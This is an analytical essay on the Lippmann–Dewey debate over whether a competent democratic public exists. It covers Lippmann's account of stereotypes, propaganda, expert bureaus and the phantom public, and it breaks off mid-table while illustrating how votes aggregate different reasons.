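# The Lippmann–Dewey debate over whether a competent public exists

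## The two writers, their books and the question between them

The Lippmann–Dewey debate was a disagreement about democracy in the 1920s between two Americans, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1889–1974) and the philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952). The democratic theory they inherited assumes that a country has a public, meaning a body of citizens who follow common affairs, reach a judgment about them and so direct the government. Lippmann held that this public is a phantom. Dewey replied that publics are real. He defined a public as the people affected by other people's dealings, and argued that publics in an industrial country are scattered but could organize.

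A century later, the question matters in practice because many institutions now ask the public what it thinks. Governments commission polls and convene panels of citizens, and some companies that build AI systems have asked samples of ordinary people what values those systems should have. The weight these answers deserve depends partly on whether a public exists and, if so, who it is.

### The two men in 1922

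Lippmann was thirty-two when he published the first of the two books that Dewey replied to. He had studied philosophy at Harvard, served for four months as secretary to the socialist mayor of Schenectady, New York, and in 1914 helped found *The New Republic*, a liberal weekly. His work during and after the First World War gave him a close view of how governments and newspapers shape what people believe. During the war he advised President Woodrow Wilson, helped draft the Fourteen Points (Wilson's statement of American war aims) and went to France as a captain in army intelligence. In 1920 he and a colleague, Charles Merz, examined how the *New York Times* had covered the Russian Revolution and found the coverage biased and inaccurate.

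Dewey was thirty years older than Lippmann and already famous. He was a leading figure in pragmatism, a philosophy that treats ideas as tools for dealing with problems and judges them by what happens when people act on them. He taught at the University of Chicago from 1894, founded an experimental school there, and moved to Columbia University in New York in 1904. In books such as *Democracy and Education* (1916), he made schooling central to self-government. He had also dealt with doubts about voters' intelligence before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes an early essay in which he responded to Henry Maine, an English jurist who thought democracy meant rule by an ignorant majority. Dewey replied by focusing on how a majority is formed.

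The two men met, in print at least, through *The New Republic*. *Walter Lippmann, John Dewey, and American Political Democracy* (Markay, 2007) describes how Dewey became a regular contributor and came to share the magazine's enthusiasm for American entry into the First World War. He wrote a series of essays supporting it and lost many of his friends on the left over them. He regretted the essays so deeply that in 1939 he was urging Americans to stay out of the next war whatever happened. Lippmann, on Markay's account, came home disappointed with the peace negotiations and alarmed at how easily public opinion had been manipulated. After these experiences, neither man could easily treat error on major public questions as a failing of the uneducated alone.

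### What the war and the national economy had done to confidence

Before the First World War, American reformers acted on the assumption that the people would choose well if the political system let them. In the Progressive Era, roughly the first two decades of the twentieth century, they won the direct election of senators and pressed for votes for women, and many states let citizens propose laws, vote on them and recall officials.

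During the war, people saw how a government could influence that judgment. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann described the work of the Committee on Public Information, the federal propaganda office under the journalist George Creel. By Creel's own count, the committee issued more than six thousand news releases and enlisted 75,000 volunteers, the Four Minute Men, who gave at least 755,190 short speeches to a combined audience of over 300 million, an average of about three speeches heard by each of the country's roughly 100 million inhabitants. The committee also sent a fortnightly periodical to 600,000 teachers and produced 1,438 designs for posters, cartoons, buttons and similar items. Lippmann thought the administration had very largely succeeded in creating "something that might almost be called one public opinion all over America."

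That remark bears directly on the later argument because a government office with an enormous staff had created the nearest thing to a single national public that Lippmann had ever seen. He added that nothing of the sort exists in peacetime.

Propaganda of this kind did not always require a plan, or even knowledge of the facts. In February 1916, during the battle of Verdun, the Germans announced that they had stormed Fort Douaumont. French headquarters had no idea how the fort had fallen, so the officers who wrote the daily bulletin made up a battle, with heavy German losses and French troops pushing past the position. The French had actually forgotten to man the fort properly while changing units, and some German soldiers had walked in through an open door. Newspapers took the bulletin to mean that the French had the fort surrounded. When, after some days, they began to ask why the garrison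 had not surrendered, the press bureau had to ask them to drop the subject. Lippmann took the story from the memoirs of the officer who edited the bulletins. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* mentions inventions that reached British readers, including the Angels of Mons, who supposedly protected retreating troops, and the German "corpse factories."

Industry had done its damage more slowly. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) quoted statistics for the years 1800 to 1918 to show the scale of the change. The world's population had grown two and a half times, its commerce 42 times, its pig iron output 77 times, its coal output 113 times and its railways 3,664 times. The railway figure must start from a later year, since steam railways did not exist in 1800. Lippmann asked the reader to infer what such uneven growth had done to customs and political arrangements that had suited small,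 settled and more or less self-contained communities.

In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) told much the same story through American institutions. They grew out of townships, where neighbors met to settle questions of roads, schools and the local peace, and the founders did not imagine much beyond a federation of such places. His best example is the electoral college. Citizens were to choose local men of known standing, who would then confer and name a president whose character they knew. By the 1920s few voters could name an elector, and an elector who used his own judgment would have looked like a traitor. Meanwhile railways, the telegraph, mass manufacture and national markets had tied together people who would never meet, but their political habits still came from the town meeting.

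By Lippmann's figures, turnout among eligible voters in presidential elections fell from 80.75 percent in 1896 to 52.36 percent in 1920, while reformers were giving voters more and more to vote on. Dewey also put turnout at about half. Turnout fell partly because 1920 was the first presidential election in which women could vote nationwide, and many of them had never voted before. Neither writer made much of this. Both took the low turnout as a sign of apathy, which they thought understandable.

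### The sequence of texts

Lippmann (1920) started with the newspapers, writing in *Liberty and the News* that the crisis of western democracy is "a crisis in journalism." Citizens govern by their opinions, and their opinions depend on the news. He complained that since the war editors had come to believe their duty was to save civilization, and that they trimmed the news accordingly. He described a British prime minister at breakfast, with the morning paper in front of him, protesting that he could not do the sensible thing about Russia because a newspaper owner had drugged the public. Yet Lippmann's argument left room for hope because it was conditional. Everything that democracy's sharpest critics alleged was true, he wrote, *if* a people had no steady supply of trustworthy news, so repairing the supply might still answer them.

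Two years later, in *Public Opinion*, Lippmann had given up on that remedy. He thought even honest newspapers could not do what democrats expected of them, because most public affairs lie beyond anyone's direct experience and readers get only thin reports that have passed through many hands. He now wanted independent bodies of experts to make the unseen facts intelligible to the people who make decisions. He also wanted to abandon what he called the "intolerable and unworkable fiction" that everyone must have a competent opinion on everything. Dewey reviewed the book in *The New Republic* that year and, in a line Markay quotes, called it "the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned."

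*The Phantom Public*, a shorter and bleaker book, followed in 1925. In it, Lippmann criticized the idea of the "omnicompetent citizen", the voter imagined by democratic theory who is informed about every public question and able to judge it, and said that he had never met one. Dewey reviewed this book favorably in *The New Republic*, as he had the previous one, under the title "Practical Democracy". Catalán's *Dos reseñas de John Dewey sobre Walter Lippmann* translates both reviews into Spanish.

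In January 1926 Dewey gave a series of lectures at Kenyon College in Ohio. After more than a year of revising and expanding them, he published them in 1927 as *The Public and Its Problems*. By then he was clearly arguing with Lippmann, though without hostility. In a footnote to a sentence admitting that the public seems to be lost, he acknowledges his debt to both of Lippmann's books for ideas that run through his whole discussion, even where his conclusions differ from Lippmann's.

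Lippmann never answered Dewey, though he lived for another forty-seven years and wrote a newspaper column for most of them. Schudson (2008), in *The "Lippmann-Dewey Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, found no reply anywhere in Lippmann's work, and no contemporary who considered Dewey's reviews a notable confrontation. Scholars began using the word "debate" in the 1980s. Markay, by contrast, writes of an extended dialogue. The dates support Schudson's account, since Dewey responded to Lippmann three times in five years without receiving a reply.

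The label "debate" has stuck all the same. Bjørkdahl (2024), in *The Problematic Public*, a collection of essays on the two writers and their reception, describes how Lippmann came to stand for rule by those who know and Dewey for grassroots participation. The two men agree on more than that contrast suggests. Dewey had Lippmann's full case in front of him when he wrote, but Lippmann never responded to Dewey's definition of a public, so a reader who wants his answer has to infer it from what he had already written.

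### Existence, competence and authority

Lippmann opened *The Phantom Public* with a passage from a 1923 lecture by Viscount Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the outbreak of the First World War. Grey called government by public opinion an admirable formula, but said it presupposes that public opinion exists and that on any particular question there is an opinion ready to decide the issue. He added that public opinion "is not necessarily a great statesman at all." Grey was raising two separate doubts, that the public may have no opinion on a question and that any opinion it does have may be poor.

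Readers of Lippmann tend to run three claims together:

- **Existence.** No public exists as a holder of opinions. Individuals have views, or can produce them when someone asks, but no body of people holds a view on the matter in common.
- **Competence.** Citizens lack what it takes to judge public questions well.
- **Authority.** The public should have little say in the decision.

Whether a public holds an opinion, whether it is competent to judge and whether its opinion should count are separate questions, as a small case shows. A water company plans to build a dam above a valley of scattered farms. Suppose the farmers have never heard of the plan. No public holds an opinion about it, but any of the farmers could judge it well once somebody explained it, and most people would say the company owes them a hearing. Now suppose they have heard of the plan and voted unanimously against it because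 they think the wall will burst. They have an opinion, but it concerns a point of engineering that none of them can assess. Still, their homes stand below the wall, which may be reason enough to give them a large say. Finally, suppose the farmers are well organized and have mastered every document, and the question is whether the company broke its contract with one of them. They have an opinion and are competent to hold it, but the judge should still decide by the contract and not by their vote.

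Lippmann makes all three claims in different chapters of *The Phantom Public*. He first argues against the ideal of the omnicompetent citizen, and from this he concludes that the public should have a restricted role. Only then does he write that the public which directs events is "a mere phantom." Dewey accepts much of the complaint about competence but resists the conclusion that the public's role should be restricted. He treats the question of whether a public exists as the real problem.

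Schudson argues that Lippmann's claim about the public's incompetence, which sounds like an insult, describes people's position rather than the people themselves. Insiders are those placed to understand and act on a matter, and everyone is an outsider on most matters. Lippmann included himself, writing that public business was his main interest and took up most of his time, yet he still could not keep up with what the theory of democracy expected of him.

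The claims that citizens judge badly and that there is no public each need a further premise, usually unstated, to support the conclusion that citizens should have little say. The first needs the premise that how much say people have should depend on their skill. The second needs the premise that nobody has a claim on a decision until a group has formed a view about it. The farmers who had not heard of the dam are a reason to doubt that second premise.

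These distinctions matter to anyone who proposes to consult the public, because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Suppose an AI developer asks ten thousand people whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a user who raises it, and sixty percent say yes. The developer now has a set of expressed views, meaning what people say when asked through a vote, a survey, a comparison of sample answers or a discussion. If many of the respondents had never thought about the matter and made up an answer, the sixty percent may not reflect an opinion that anyone holds, and a bigger sample would only measure the same made-up answers more precisely. Those respondents would need time and some way to work out a view together. If the respondents do hold a view but know little about how such systems behave, the remedy is better information or a question closer to what they do know.

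Even if the view is settled and well informed, the developer can still ask why it should bind anyone, and why these ten thousand people should decide instead of the system's users, the citizens of some other country, or doctors. These questions are about whether the view is an authoritative input, meaning one that a decision-maker has reason to follow because of whose view it is, beyond any reason to think it correct. Evidence that the respondents are wise or ignorant does not settle this, so a developer who shows that most people misunderstand its product has not yet shown that it may do as it likes.

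## Lippmann's account of how people form opinions about events they cannot see

Lippmann opens *Public Opinion* with an island where a few English, French and German people were living in 1914. No cable reached it, and the British mail steamer called once every sixty days. In mid-September the whole colony went to the quay, eager to hear from the captain how a French murder trial had ended. Instead they learned that Britain and France had been at war with Germany for more than six weeks, during which the islanders had treated one another as friends although they were enemies.

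The islanders had reasoned sensibly from the last newspaper to arrive. Most people in Europe had also relied on outdated news, though for a shorter time, perhaps six days or six hours. As late as July 25, Lippmann writes, people all over the world were making goods they would not be able to ship and buying goods they would not be able to import.

Lippmann called the picture on which the islanders acted a *pseudo-environment*. It is a simplified picture of the world, built largely from reports. People respond to this picture, but their responses take effect in the real world. An Englishman on the island who agreed in August to sell his crop to a Hamburg merchant would have made a bargain that was reasonable given his picture of the world, but impossible to carry out because Britain and Germany were at war.

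Lippmann also calls these pictures fictions, a term he uses for anything from a hallucination to a scientist's deliberately simplified model, without implying that they are lies. He argues that everyone needs them because the world is too large and changes too fast to know directly. The danger is that people may not know how far their pictures differ from the world.

### From the event to the picture

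Only a slow ship delayed the news for the islanders. Lippmann finds several obstacles to learning about most public events, starting with the people who control access to the facts. At Verdun, French officers invented a battle to explain the loss of a fort, and the intelligence bureau raised its estimate of German casualties by about a hundred thousand every fortnight. The French bulletins repeated the German losses daily and left out the French dead, so readers concluded that France was winning the war of attrition without anyone arguing it. Privacy also keeps facts from the public in peacetime, since company directors and cabinets meet in private.

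The news that does get out spreads unevenly. People talk mostly to others in their social set, which determines the sources they can respectably believe. Even educated people with easy access to newspapers give public affairs little time. One survey covered 1,761 college students in New York, and another drew replies from about 2,300 business and professional men in Chicago. In these surveys, between 70 and 75 percent of those who answered estimated that they read newspapers for about fifteen minutes a day. Lippmann warned against taking the figure literally, because few people can judge how long fifteen minutes is and busy men like to seem quick readers.

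News reports of distant events also have to be short. Lippmann gives the example of a Korean commission in Washington that accused the Japanese army of atrocities. Eyewitnesses had spoken to people who wrote reports and sent them five thousand miles to the commission. The commission drew up a statement, and a correspondent took enough from it to fill three and a half inches of print. A reader of those few lines could hardly tell how much to believe.

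Lippmann argues that readers fill in what a news report leaves out with *stereotypes*, ready-made mental pictures that shape what they notice and how they interpret it. We "define first and then see," he says. When a group of New England college students defined the word "alien", which in law means someone who is not a citizen, their answers included "a person against the government" and "an enemy from a foreign land." They would have understood a news item about aliens differently than a lawyer would.

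Lippmann's main evidence that even eyewitnesses misreport what they see is a scene that the organizers of a psychology congress in Göttingen staged for their audience. A clown burst into the hall, chased by an armed man. They fought, the pursuer fired, and both ran out, all in about twenty seconds. The president immediately asked for written accounts, on the pretext of a judicial inquiry, and forty people handed one in. Only one got less than 20 percent of the main facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half wrong. In thirty-four of the accounts, at least a tenth of the details were invented.

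Lippmann concludes that the witnesses saw their stereotype of a brawl, but his evidence does not quite establish this. He gives only error rates, which show that trained observers make things up. To show that a stereotype shaped their accounts, he would also need evidence that the invented details resembled the brawls people expect.

Lippmann does not think people could or should give up stereotypes. Seeing everything afresh would exhaust anyone, and many stereotypes are accurate enough to be useful. But people also hold on to them because a familiar picture of the world protects their place in it. Aristotle taught that some people are slaves by nature, and a slaveholder who believed this could take his slaves' servile work as proof that nature had meant them for it. A person who encounters something that contradicts a stereotype may dismiss it as an exception or, if curious enough, revise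 the stereotype.

The islanders did not know that war had broken out because the steamer had not yet brought the news. Until it arrived, they relied on their existing picture of Europe, in which an Englishman and a German could be neighbors, and kept treating one another that way. The same steps explain a less forgivable case in the United States Senate.

On the morning of September 29, 1919, senators read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast on British orders, without the Navy Department's approval. Senator Knox of Pennsylvania demanded an investigation. Half a minute later a colleague asked what would have happened if marines had been killed, and Knox, forgetting that he had just asked whether the story was true, answered that it would have meant war. The story suited the Republicans, who were fighting President Wilson's plan to join the new League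 of Nations. The Democratic leader defended the landing as legal. Both parties were now treating the report as fact, although the resolution before them proposed to check it. A few days later it turned out that the Italian government had asked for the marines, to protect Italians, and had thanked their commander.

These men were trained lawyers whose job included foreign policy, so Lippmann's account does not support the idea that the educated see public affairs clearly and the masses do not. He even refuses to draw conclusions about human ability from political behavior, since people have only been observed responding to a very inadequate picture of their society. The case is also more hopeful in one respect, because somebody had the facts and could supply them within days. The Senate went wrong by debating before it asked for them.

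### One vote from many wishes

It is hard to explain how people with different pictures of events form a common will. Some writers of the time attributed it to a national soul or group mind. Lippmann thought that a close look at how politicians work made that explanation unnecessary.

Lippmann starts from the idea that feelings outlast their causes. Someone reads about a distant event and grows angry. The details fade but the anger stays, and a word or a name can now arouse it as well as the original news did. A *symbol* in this sense is a word, name or image to which people can attach quite different feelings. Suppose one man dislikes the League of Nations, another hates President Wilson and a third is afraid of organized labor. A politician who asked them to agree on a program would divide them. But if he speaks for "Americanism", the first takes it to mean independence, the second the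 rejection of Wilson, and the third resistance to revolution, so all three vote for him.

Charles Evans Hughes, the Republican candidate for president in 1916, needed votes both from people who favored Britain and France in the war and from people who favored Germany. He promised "the unflinching maintenance of all American rights on land and sea." Voters could hear this as a threat to Germany if they blamed its submarines for violating those rights, or to Britain if they blamed its navy.

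Lippmann had used the technique himself when he helped draft Wilson's Fourteen Points. He explains why the eighth point says that the wrong done to France over Alsace-Lorraine in 1871 "should be righted" rather than that France should get the territory back. The drafters were unsure whether all the French, let alone the British and Italians, would go on fighting for outright annexation. They specified 1871 because French officials hoped to use the name "Alsace-Lorraine" to claim the Saar valley, which had belonged to the region in 1814 but not in 1871. Almost everyone welcomed the Fourteen Points because they could find a private hope in them. Those hopes conflicted when the treaty had to be written, and the European statesmen satisfied the ones held by their most powerful supporters at home.

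Lippmann argues that large numbers of people acting together can applaud, strike, boycott or vote, but cannot draft or negotiate. For practical purposes, they can only say yes or no to a choice that a few people have prepared. He thinks this is true even of a referendum, because a voter who thinks of a brilliant amendment while holding the ballot paper has no way to propose it.

Lippmann applies this to the election of 1920, in which about sixteen million people voted Republican and nine million Democratic. The American ambassador in London announced that the voters had been voting on the League of Nations. But some Republicans expected their party to kill the League, and others thought a Republican victory was the best way to get it, while many southern Democrats voted, as they always did, to preserve the social system of the South. The vote settled who would be president, but it could not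 show what the country thought about the League or that the country held any single opinion.

This argument is about whether a common opinion exists, not about its quality. The total would have been just as hard to interpret even if each of those voters had been perfectly informed. The argument does not prove that common opinions never exist, and Lippmann allows that a grievance can be so plain that many people react alike with hardly any leadership. He went further only in 1925, when he called the public that directs events a phantom.

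Lippmann calls leaders' deliberate use of these processes the *manufacture of consent*. A leader begins by voicing what the audience already feels, sometimes just by telling a good story or airing a shared complaint. Once they trust him, he presents a plan that their feelings did not dictate but that he can connect to those feelings. He also has the documents, has attended the meetings, and decides what to release. Since no official can publish everything, Lippmann reasons, every official is to some degree a censor and a propagandist. The practice was ancient, but psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved it, and he expected it to "alter every political calculation."

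Lippmann expresses mixed views on the "manufacture of consent," though many people now think he recommended it. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky made the phrase famous when they adapted it for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), their critique of the American press. Lippmann warns that symbols let a few people "fatten on many" and lead others into agony for purposes they do not understand. Yet he also approves of the Allied generals Foch and Wilson, who foresaw a disaster on the western front in March 1918 and kept quiet in public. He thought an open quarrel would have broken up the armies, and he says that in an emergency two conflicting opinions can do more harm than a single wrong one. But the leaders decide what counts as an emergency, and Lippmann himself quotes a staff officer, Captain Peter Wright, who had watched generals read their own publicity every morning until they believed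 it.

### Why better newspapers were not enough

Lippmann lost faith in better news because he came to distinguish news from truth. He admits in a footnote that he had not understood this distinction clearly enough to state it in *Liberty and the News*. In his account, news signals that something has happened, while truth requires someone to find the hidden facts, relate them to one another and make a picture on which people can act. The two coincide only where an event has a definite shape that somebody can record.

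Lippmann argues that news is reliable when somebody keeps a good record of the events, as with share prices and election results. He gives the example of a broker, John Smith, whom no newspaper mentions for ten years. In the eleventh he is ruined, and reporters have the story within minutes of his lawyer filing the papers at the county clerk's office. They can report accurately that Smith has failed, but honest reporters could explain why in a hundred different ways. Lippmann compares most other news to a baseball game without scoring or fixed positions, in which a reporter could write down only the umpire's decisions, the noise of the crowd and some men running about on a field.

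Lippmann concludes that the usual way of reporting news works against people who have no orderly way to press their claims. Bad conditions in a steel mill are not news on an ordinary day. They become news when a health board publishes a death rate or when the workers strike, and in a strike readers notice the walkout and the inconvenience to themselves. Editors occasionally sent reporters to investigate earlier, but no daily paper could do this routinely. Finding out the truth about the steelworkers of Pittsburgh had taken a staff of investigators, a great deal of time and several thick volumes.

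Press agents filled this gap by giving reporters a clear story, and they were paid by one of the parties to it. Shortly before the war, New York newspapers counted about 1,200 press agents working in the city.

The novelist Upton Sinclair offered the rival explanation in *The Brass Check*, arguing that rich owners were corrupting the news. Lippmann replied that if this were the root of the problem, socialist papers ought to be truthful, yet Sinclair did not advise anyone to rely on them. This is a fair argument against ownership as the only cause, but it shows little about how much ownership matters, and Lippmann gives no count of errors in either kind of paper. Schudson, who defends Lippmann on most other points, accepts the media scholar James Carey's complaint that the book contains relatively little on how governments and markets distort the news. *Public Opinion* does explain that newspapers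 depend on the prosperous readers whom advertisers want to reach. Lippmann's main point still holds despite the complaint, because even an honest and independent editor cannot report from one edition to the next what nobody has recorded.

### Bureaus that inform but do not decide

Lippmann thought newspapers could report accurately only what someone had recorded, so he proposed expert bodies that would record more. They would measure social conditions and the results of policy, much as an auditor examines a company's books, and report to officials. The public would benefit indirectly, because officials would make better-informed decisions and newspapers would have exact information to report.

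Lippmann drew his models for expert work from existing institutions. Schudson points to the chapter "Intelligence Work", in which Lippmann praises the Census Bureau, the Geological Survey and the Department of Agriculture, and attributes the excellence of the British diplomatic service to its separation of gathering knowledge from controlling policy. The expert's influence depends on "not caring, in his expert self, what decision is made." The expert represents what officials would otherwise overlook, including people without votes, people not yet born and events out of sight. These experts correct the picture in the minds of the people who rule. Schudson stresses that they do not rule themselves or tell the public what to think.

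A bureau of this sort could have told the Senate who had asked for the marines. It would help less in a dispute where both sides have the facts right, such as one between a landlord and a tenant who agree on every figure in a rent survey but want different rents. Schudson objects that Lippmann assumes separate interests can be reconciled once everyone sees clearly.

A deeper objection is that someone has to choose which facts to report. The staff of a bureau that counts the unemployed must decide whether to include a man who has given up looking for work, a mother who would take a job if someone could mind her children, and a miner who gets two shifts a week. Each way of counting can be accurate, but the totals may differ enormously, and an official who sees only the lowest has less reason to act. The staff have therefore influenced the policy before anyone has proposed one, even if they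 have no preference about what the official does.

*Public Opinion* supplies the best support for this objection. Lippmann argues there that people's moral codes largely determine which facts they see. The heads of the great trusts saw efficiency and progress in their companies, while the competitors they had ruined saw waste and restraint of trade, and each side had volumes of statistics. He adds that a little expertise can make someone more inclined to force facts into a favorite pattern. His own proposal is not neutral either. He would judge governments by whether they provide a minimum of things he valued: health, decent housing, material necessities, education, freedom, pleasures and beauty. He hoped to make such standards exact, but some of these things are much easier to measure than others, so an official who relied on the measurements would probably attend to housing before beauty.

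Lippmann's best reply is to admit that selection involves values and to say who should answer for it. He comes close to this in a passage about coal. Engineers can estimate how much coal remains, how fast industry is burning it and what other fuels might replace it. Somebody must then decide how much the living should give up for posterity, and whether posterity means their grandchildren or everyone for the next hundred years. Lippmann treats that decision as a further step, which the engineers' figures inform but do not settle. Similarly, a bureau could publish three unemployment totals, each with its definition, and leave elected officials to defend the one they use, while anyone who thought all three misleading could ask for another.

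Lippmann could also argue that without the bureau, officials would still work from a selection of facts, but it would be made by press agents and party managers, who have every reason to hide how they chose the facts. People can at least challenge a definition that is public. Lippmann also says that news improves as institutions formally represent all the interests concerned, and those interests could use that standing to dispute what a bureau measures.

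This seems a good answer where people disagree about a definition. It is weaker where something is missing altogether, because readers can't tell from a table that nobody thought to include a column. Someone has to notice that a thing is worth measuring, and often that is the person who suffers from it. The men in a steel mill, for example, know that the air is bad before any statistician thinks of testing it. Dewey would make a similar point against government by experts.

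## Lippmann's argument that the public is a phantom

After proposing that experts inform officials, Lippmann turned to ordinary citizens in *The Phantom Public*. He argued that nobody can be the citizen democratic theory imagines and, separately, that no single public exists to direct the government.

### Why no citizen can judge everything

Lippmann spread the argument about competence over several chapters. Put in order, it goes like this:

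1. People can give public affairs only a little of their time and attention.
2. Public questions are numerous and change faster than anyone can learn about them.
3. To judge a question on its merits, a person needs an insider's knowledge of it, and everyone is an insider on only a few questions.
4. So no citizen is omnicompetent, and a theory of democracy that relies on omnicompetent citizens relies on people who do not exist.

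Lippmann took his evidence about attention from a study of nonvoters in Chicago's 1923 mayoral election by Charles Merriam and Harvey Gosnell of the University of Chicago. About 1.4 million people were eligible, 900,000 registered and 723,000 voted. Interviewers spoke to thousands of nonvoters. About 30 percent had, or claimed to have, a serious obstacle, such as illness or absence from the city. The other 70 percent, who represented about half a million Chicagoans, said that the polls were crowded, that they did not want to tell their age, that a husband objected, or that they had not known there was an election. About a quarter of those interviewed said they had no interest at all.

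These figures support the claim about attention but show little about competence. Someone who skips a mayoral election may understand the city well and expect both candidates to run it the same way, and a voter may know nothing about either candidate. Lippmann sympathized with the non-voters because, by his own account, he fell short of the ideal too.

To show how much democratic theory required of citizens, Lippmann read school and college citizenship textbooks. One of them had five hundred pages on the problems of cities, states, trusts, banks, railroads, farms and foreign nations, and its eleven pages on cities alone described twelve smaller problems. The author never explained how a student with a job and children was supposed to keep up with all these problems. Lippmann asked how such a person could decide whether to spend Thursday on the subways of Brooklyn or on the Manchurian Railway.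 If he chose the subways, he would have to catch up on what he had missed on Wednesday, when he was busy with farm credit in Montana.

Lippmann bases his claim about insiders on a contrast between two kinds of decision. A mechanic choosing between jobs with the Pennsylvania Railroad and the Erie has a few definite options and will live with the result. As a voter, the same mechanic is supposed to decide how the nation should regulate all its railroads. The railroads publish accounts that might help him, but only some executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' representatives read them. Lippmann compares the outsider to someone trying to steer a ship from dry land, and calls him "necessarily ignorant, usually irrelevant and often meddlesome."

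Schudson attributes those words to the critics of democracy whom Lippmann was describing, but in the book they are Lippmann's own. Lippmann does reject the critics' belief that a masterful few are born to rule an ignorant many. He says that excellent car manufacturers and scientists often talk nonsense about politics because their skills are in other fields.

### Five ways to make a better citizen

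Lippmann considered five proposals for producing the citizen that democracy seemed to need. The crudest was eugenics, which had a wide following in the 1920s. Writers such as Madison Grant and Lothrop Stoddard prescribed who should marry whom. Lippmann remarked that the writers most certain about how to breed ability had the weakest scientific reputations, and that biologists did not know what political excellence was, let alone how to breed it.

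Writers who were optimistic about democracy usually ended their books by placing their hope in education. Lippmann objected that problems change faster than teachers can understand them and explain them to children, so a student who had mastered the issues of 1925 would not be ready for those of 1935. He thought schools could at best teach a general way of approaching new problems, which political theorists had yet to work out. He added that even people of genius would give only a little of their time to public affairs.

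Other reformers wanted citizens to vote more often and on more issues. Lippmann replied that asking a voter again about a question whose details he cannot follow will not help him understand it. He also accused these reformers of assuming what they had to prove, that a popular will existed and had only to be expressed.

The socialists argued that votes would mean little while a few people owned most of the property. Lippmann agreed that property brings more influence than a vote, but he thought that public ownership and votes on how to run industry would only add to a burden that citizens were already failing to carry. This reply overlooks that, by his own standards, a miner who votes on how to ventilate his mine is an insider on that question, and probably knows more about it than about the tariff. Voting at work might therefore bring some decisions closer to the people who understand them.

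### Good intentions, mistaken facts and rival values

Lippmann answered the remaining proposal, to teach people better morals, with a fable about a professor who is walking in the woods at twilight, deep in thought, and bumps into a tree. He raises his hat, bows and says, "Excuse me, sir, I thought you were a tree." The professor has a sound moral code and follows it exactly, and he is mistaken only about what he bumped into.

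Lippmann then asks the reader to imagine the professor casting a vote and running into the Fordney-McCumber tariff, a 1922 law that raised American import duties. If the professor votes for the tariff because he wants to help the poor, he can't know from that wish alone whether it will raise wages or only the price of shoes.

Lippmann argued that even perfect knowledge of the facts would not be enough, because people's moral codes conflict. He borrowed an example from Darwin. Bumblebees fertilize purple clover, field mice rob the bees' nests, and cats hunt the mice, so the more old ladies keep cats in a village, the better the clover grows and the better the cattle eat. A person who likes beef will approve of the old ladies, but a field mouse would think them monsters, even if both accept the same facts.

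Lippmann's example from human affairs was the price of wheat. In 1925 American farmers complained that a bushel bought fewer manufactured goods than it had in 1913. Lippmann knew of no principle that fixed how much it ought to buy, or whether the farmers' standard of living should rise at the manufacturers' expense. In a later chapter he went further and said that any opinion about right and wrong holds only for some people at some time and place. Disagreement alone does not prove this, since one side may be mistaken. His argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody can settle moral disputes by appealing to a code that everyone already accepts.

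The conflict of values also weakens the case for leaving decisions to insiders. Someone who knows the grain trade can predict how a higher price would affect farmers and factory workers, but he can't work out from that knowledge whose gain matters more. Lippmann wanted the parties to a dispute to settle it themselves, partly because they know what the trouble is and partly because a settlement works better if they have consented to it. The second reason supports giving people a say whether or not they are experts.

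Lippmann argues that we can trust a senator with a farm bill just as we trust doctors without knowing medicine and engine drivers without being able to drive a locomotive. The comparison is imperfect because a senator's constituents often want different things from the same bill, whereas a doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, and the passengers on a train have all chosen where it is going.

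### Whether anyone believed in the omnicompetent citizen

Dewey suspected that Lippmann was attacking a straw man. In his 1925 review, which Catalán translates, he writes that most of the people who actually pushed for democratic government had more modest aims. They wanted the people to be the final judge of important matters and rulers to face the voters from time to time. Dewey thought grander theories about the voter mostly came later, to justify governments that had grown up for other reasons. Schudson thinks the charge is partly fair.

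Lippmann had a real target, but it was a set of habits and institutions more than a theory that any philosopher had defended. He could point to the textbook with its twelve problems of the city, and to the state ballots on which voters chose judges, nominated candidates and decided on laws. Only an omnicompetent citizen could fill in such a ballot well, even if nobody who printed it professed to believe in such citizens.

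The larger difficulty is that refuting the ideal of a citizen who can judge everything proves little, because citizens may still judge some things well. One person might follow the schools closely and ignore the navy, while a neighbor does the reverse, and together they would cover more than either could alone. Lippmann would reply that even the neighbor who reads about the navy every day is an outsider to it, so much of the argument depends on his claim that only insiders can judge a question on its merits.

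Lippmann's claim that outsiders cannot judge public questions well seems too strong. Jurors usually know nothing about a case when they enter the courtroom, yet they decide it after hearing the evidence. Lippmann could answer that a jury has several days for one case, while the public has thousands of questions and half an hour with the newspaper. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that outsiders could not judge well if they had the time and the evidence.

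An early review in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* came close to this point. The reviewer accepted everything Lippmann said against the omnicompetent citizen, but noticed that Lippmann expected people to give up a deeply rooted theory of democracy while treating the public's present behavior as the limit of what it could ever do. Lippmann also saw no reason to think that adding up many people's ignorance would produce good judgment. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether individual errors cancel in a large group.

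### Why there is no single public to hold an opinion

The argument about existence starts from individuals:

1. Only individuals think and act. "Society" is a name for their relations with one another, and it has no mind of its own.
2. The people who make up "the public" change from one issue to the next.
3. People who vote the same way may have different reasons, so the result shows which side they support but does not state a thought that they share.
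4. So no single, continuing public holds opinions and directs events by expressing them.

Lippmann illustrated the claim about individuals with ordinary cases. He wrote that painters, not "the artistic spirit of the age," do the painting, and that a merchant exports goods, although people say the country does. He thought treating society as a person did practical harm, because nationalist leaders and social reformers could present their own plans as the purpose of the whole people. He later gave the example of an oil prospector who gets into a dispute abroad and whose fellow citizens treat it as a quarrel between nations.

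The membership of the public changes from one dispute to another. Farmers who depend on a railroad may be the public during a railroad strike. When Congress debates a tariff on farm goods, the farmers are among the parties to the dispute, and the public may include the railroad men who were on strike. A lasting public could still exist despite these changes, just as a university survives although its students leave every few years, and the law defines an electorate that lasts from one election to the next. But the electorate as a whole does not follow the strike or the tariff. Lippmann denied that any such body pays continuous attention and directs what happens.

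The claim about votes takes up an idea from *Public Opinion*, that people with different wishes can unite behind one symbol. Lippmann now put it in a kind of algebra. Voters may mark their ballots for reasons *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on up to *a*ₙ, but each mark counts simply as *A*. Suppose a town of a hundred voters decides whether to close its main street to cars:

| Voters | Vote | Reason |
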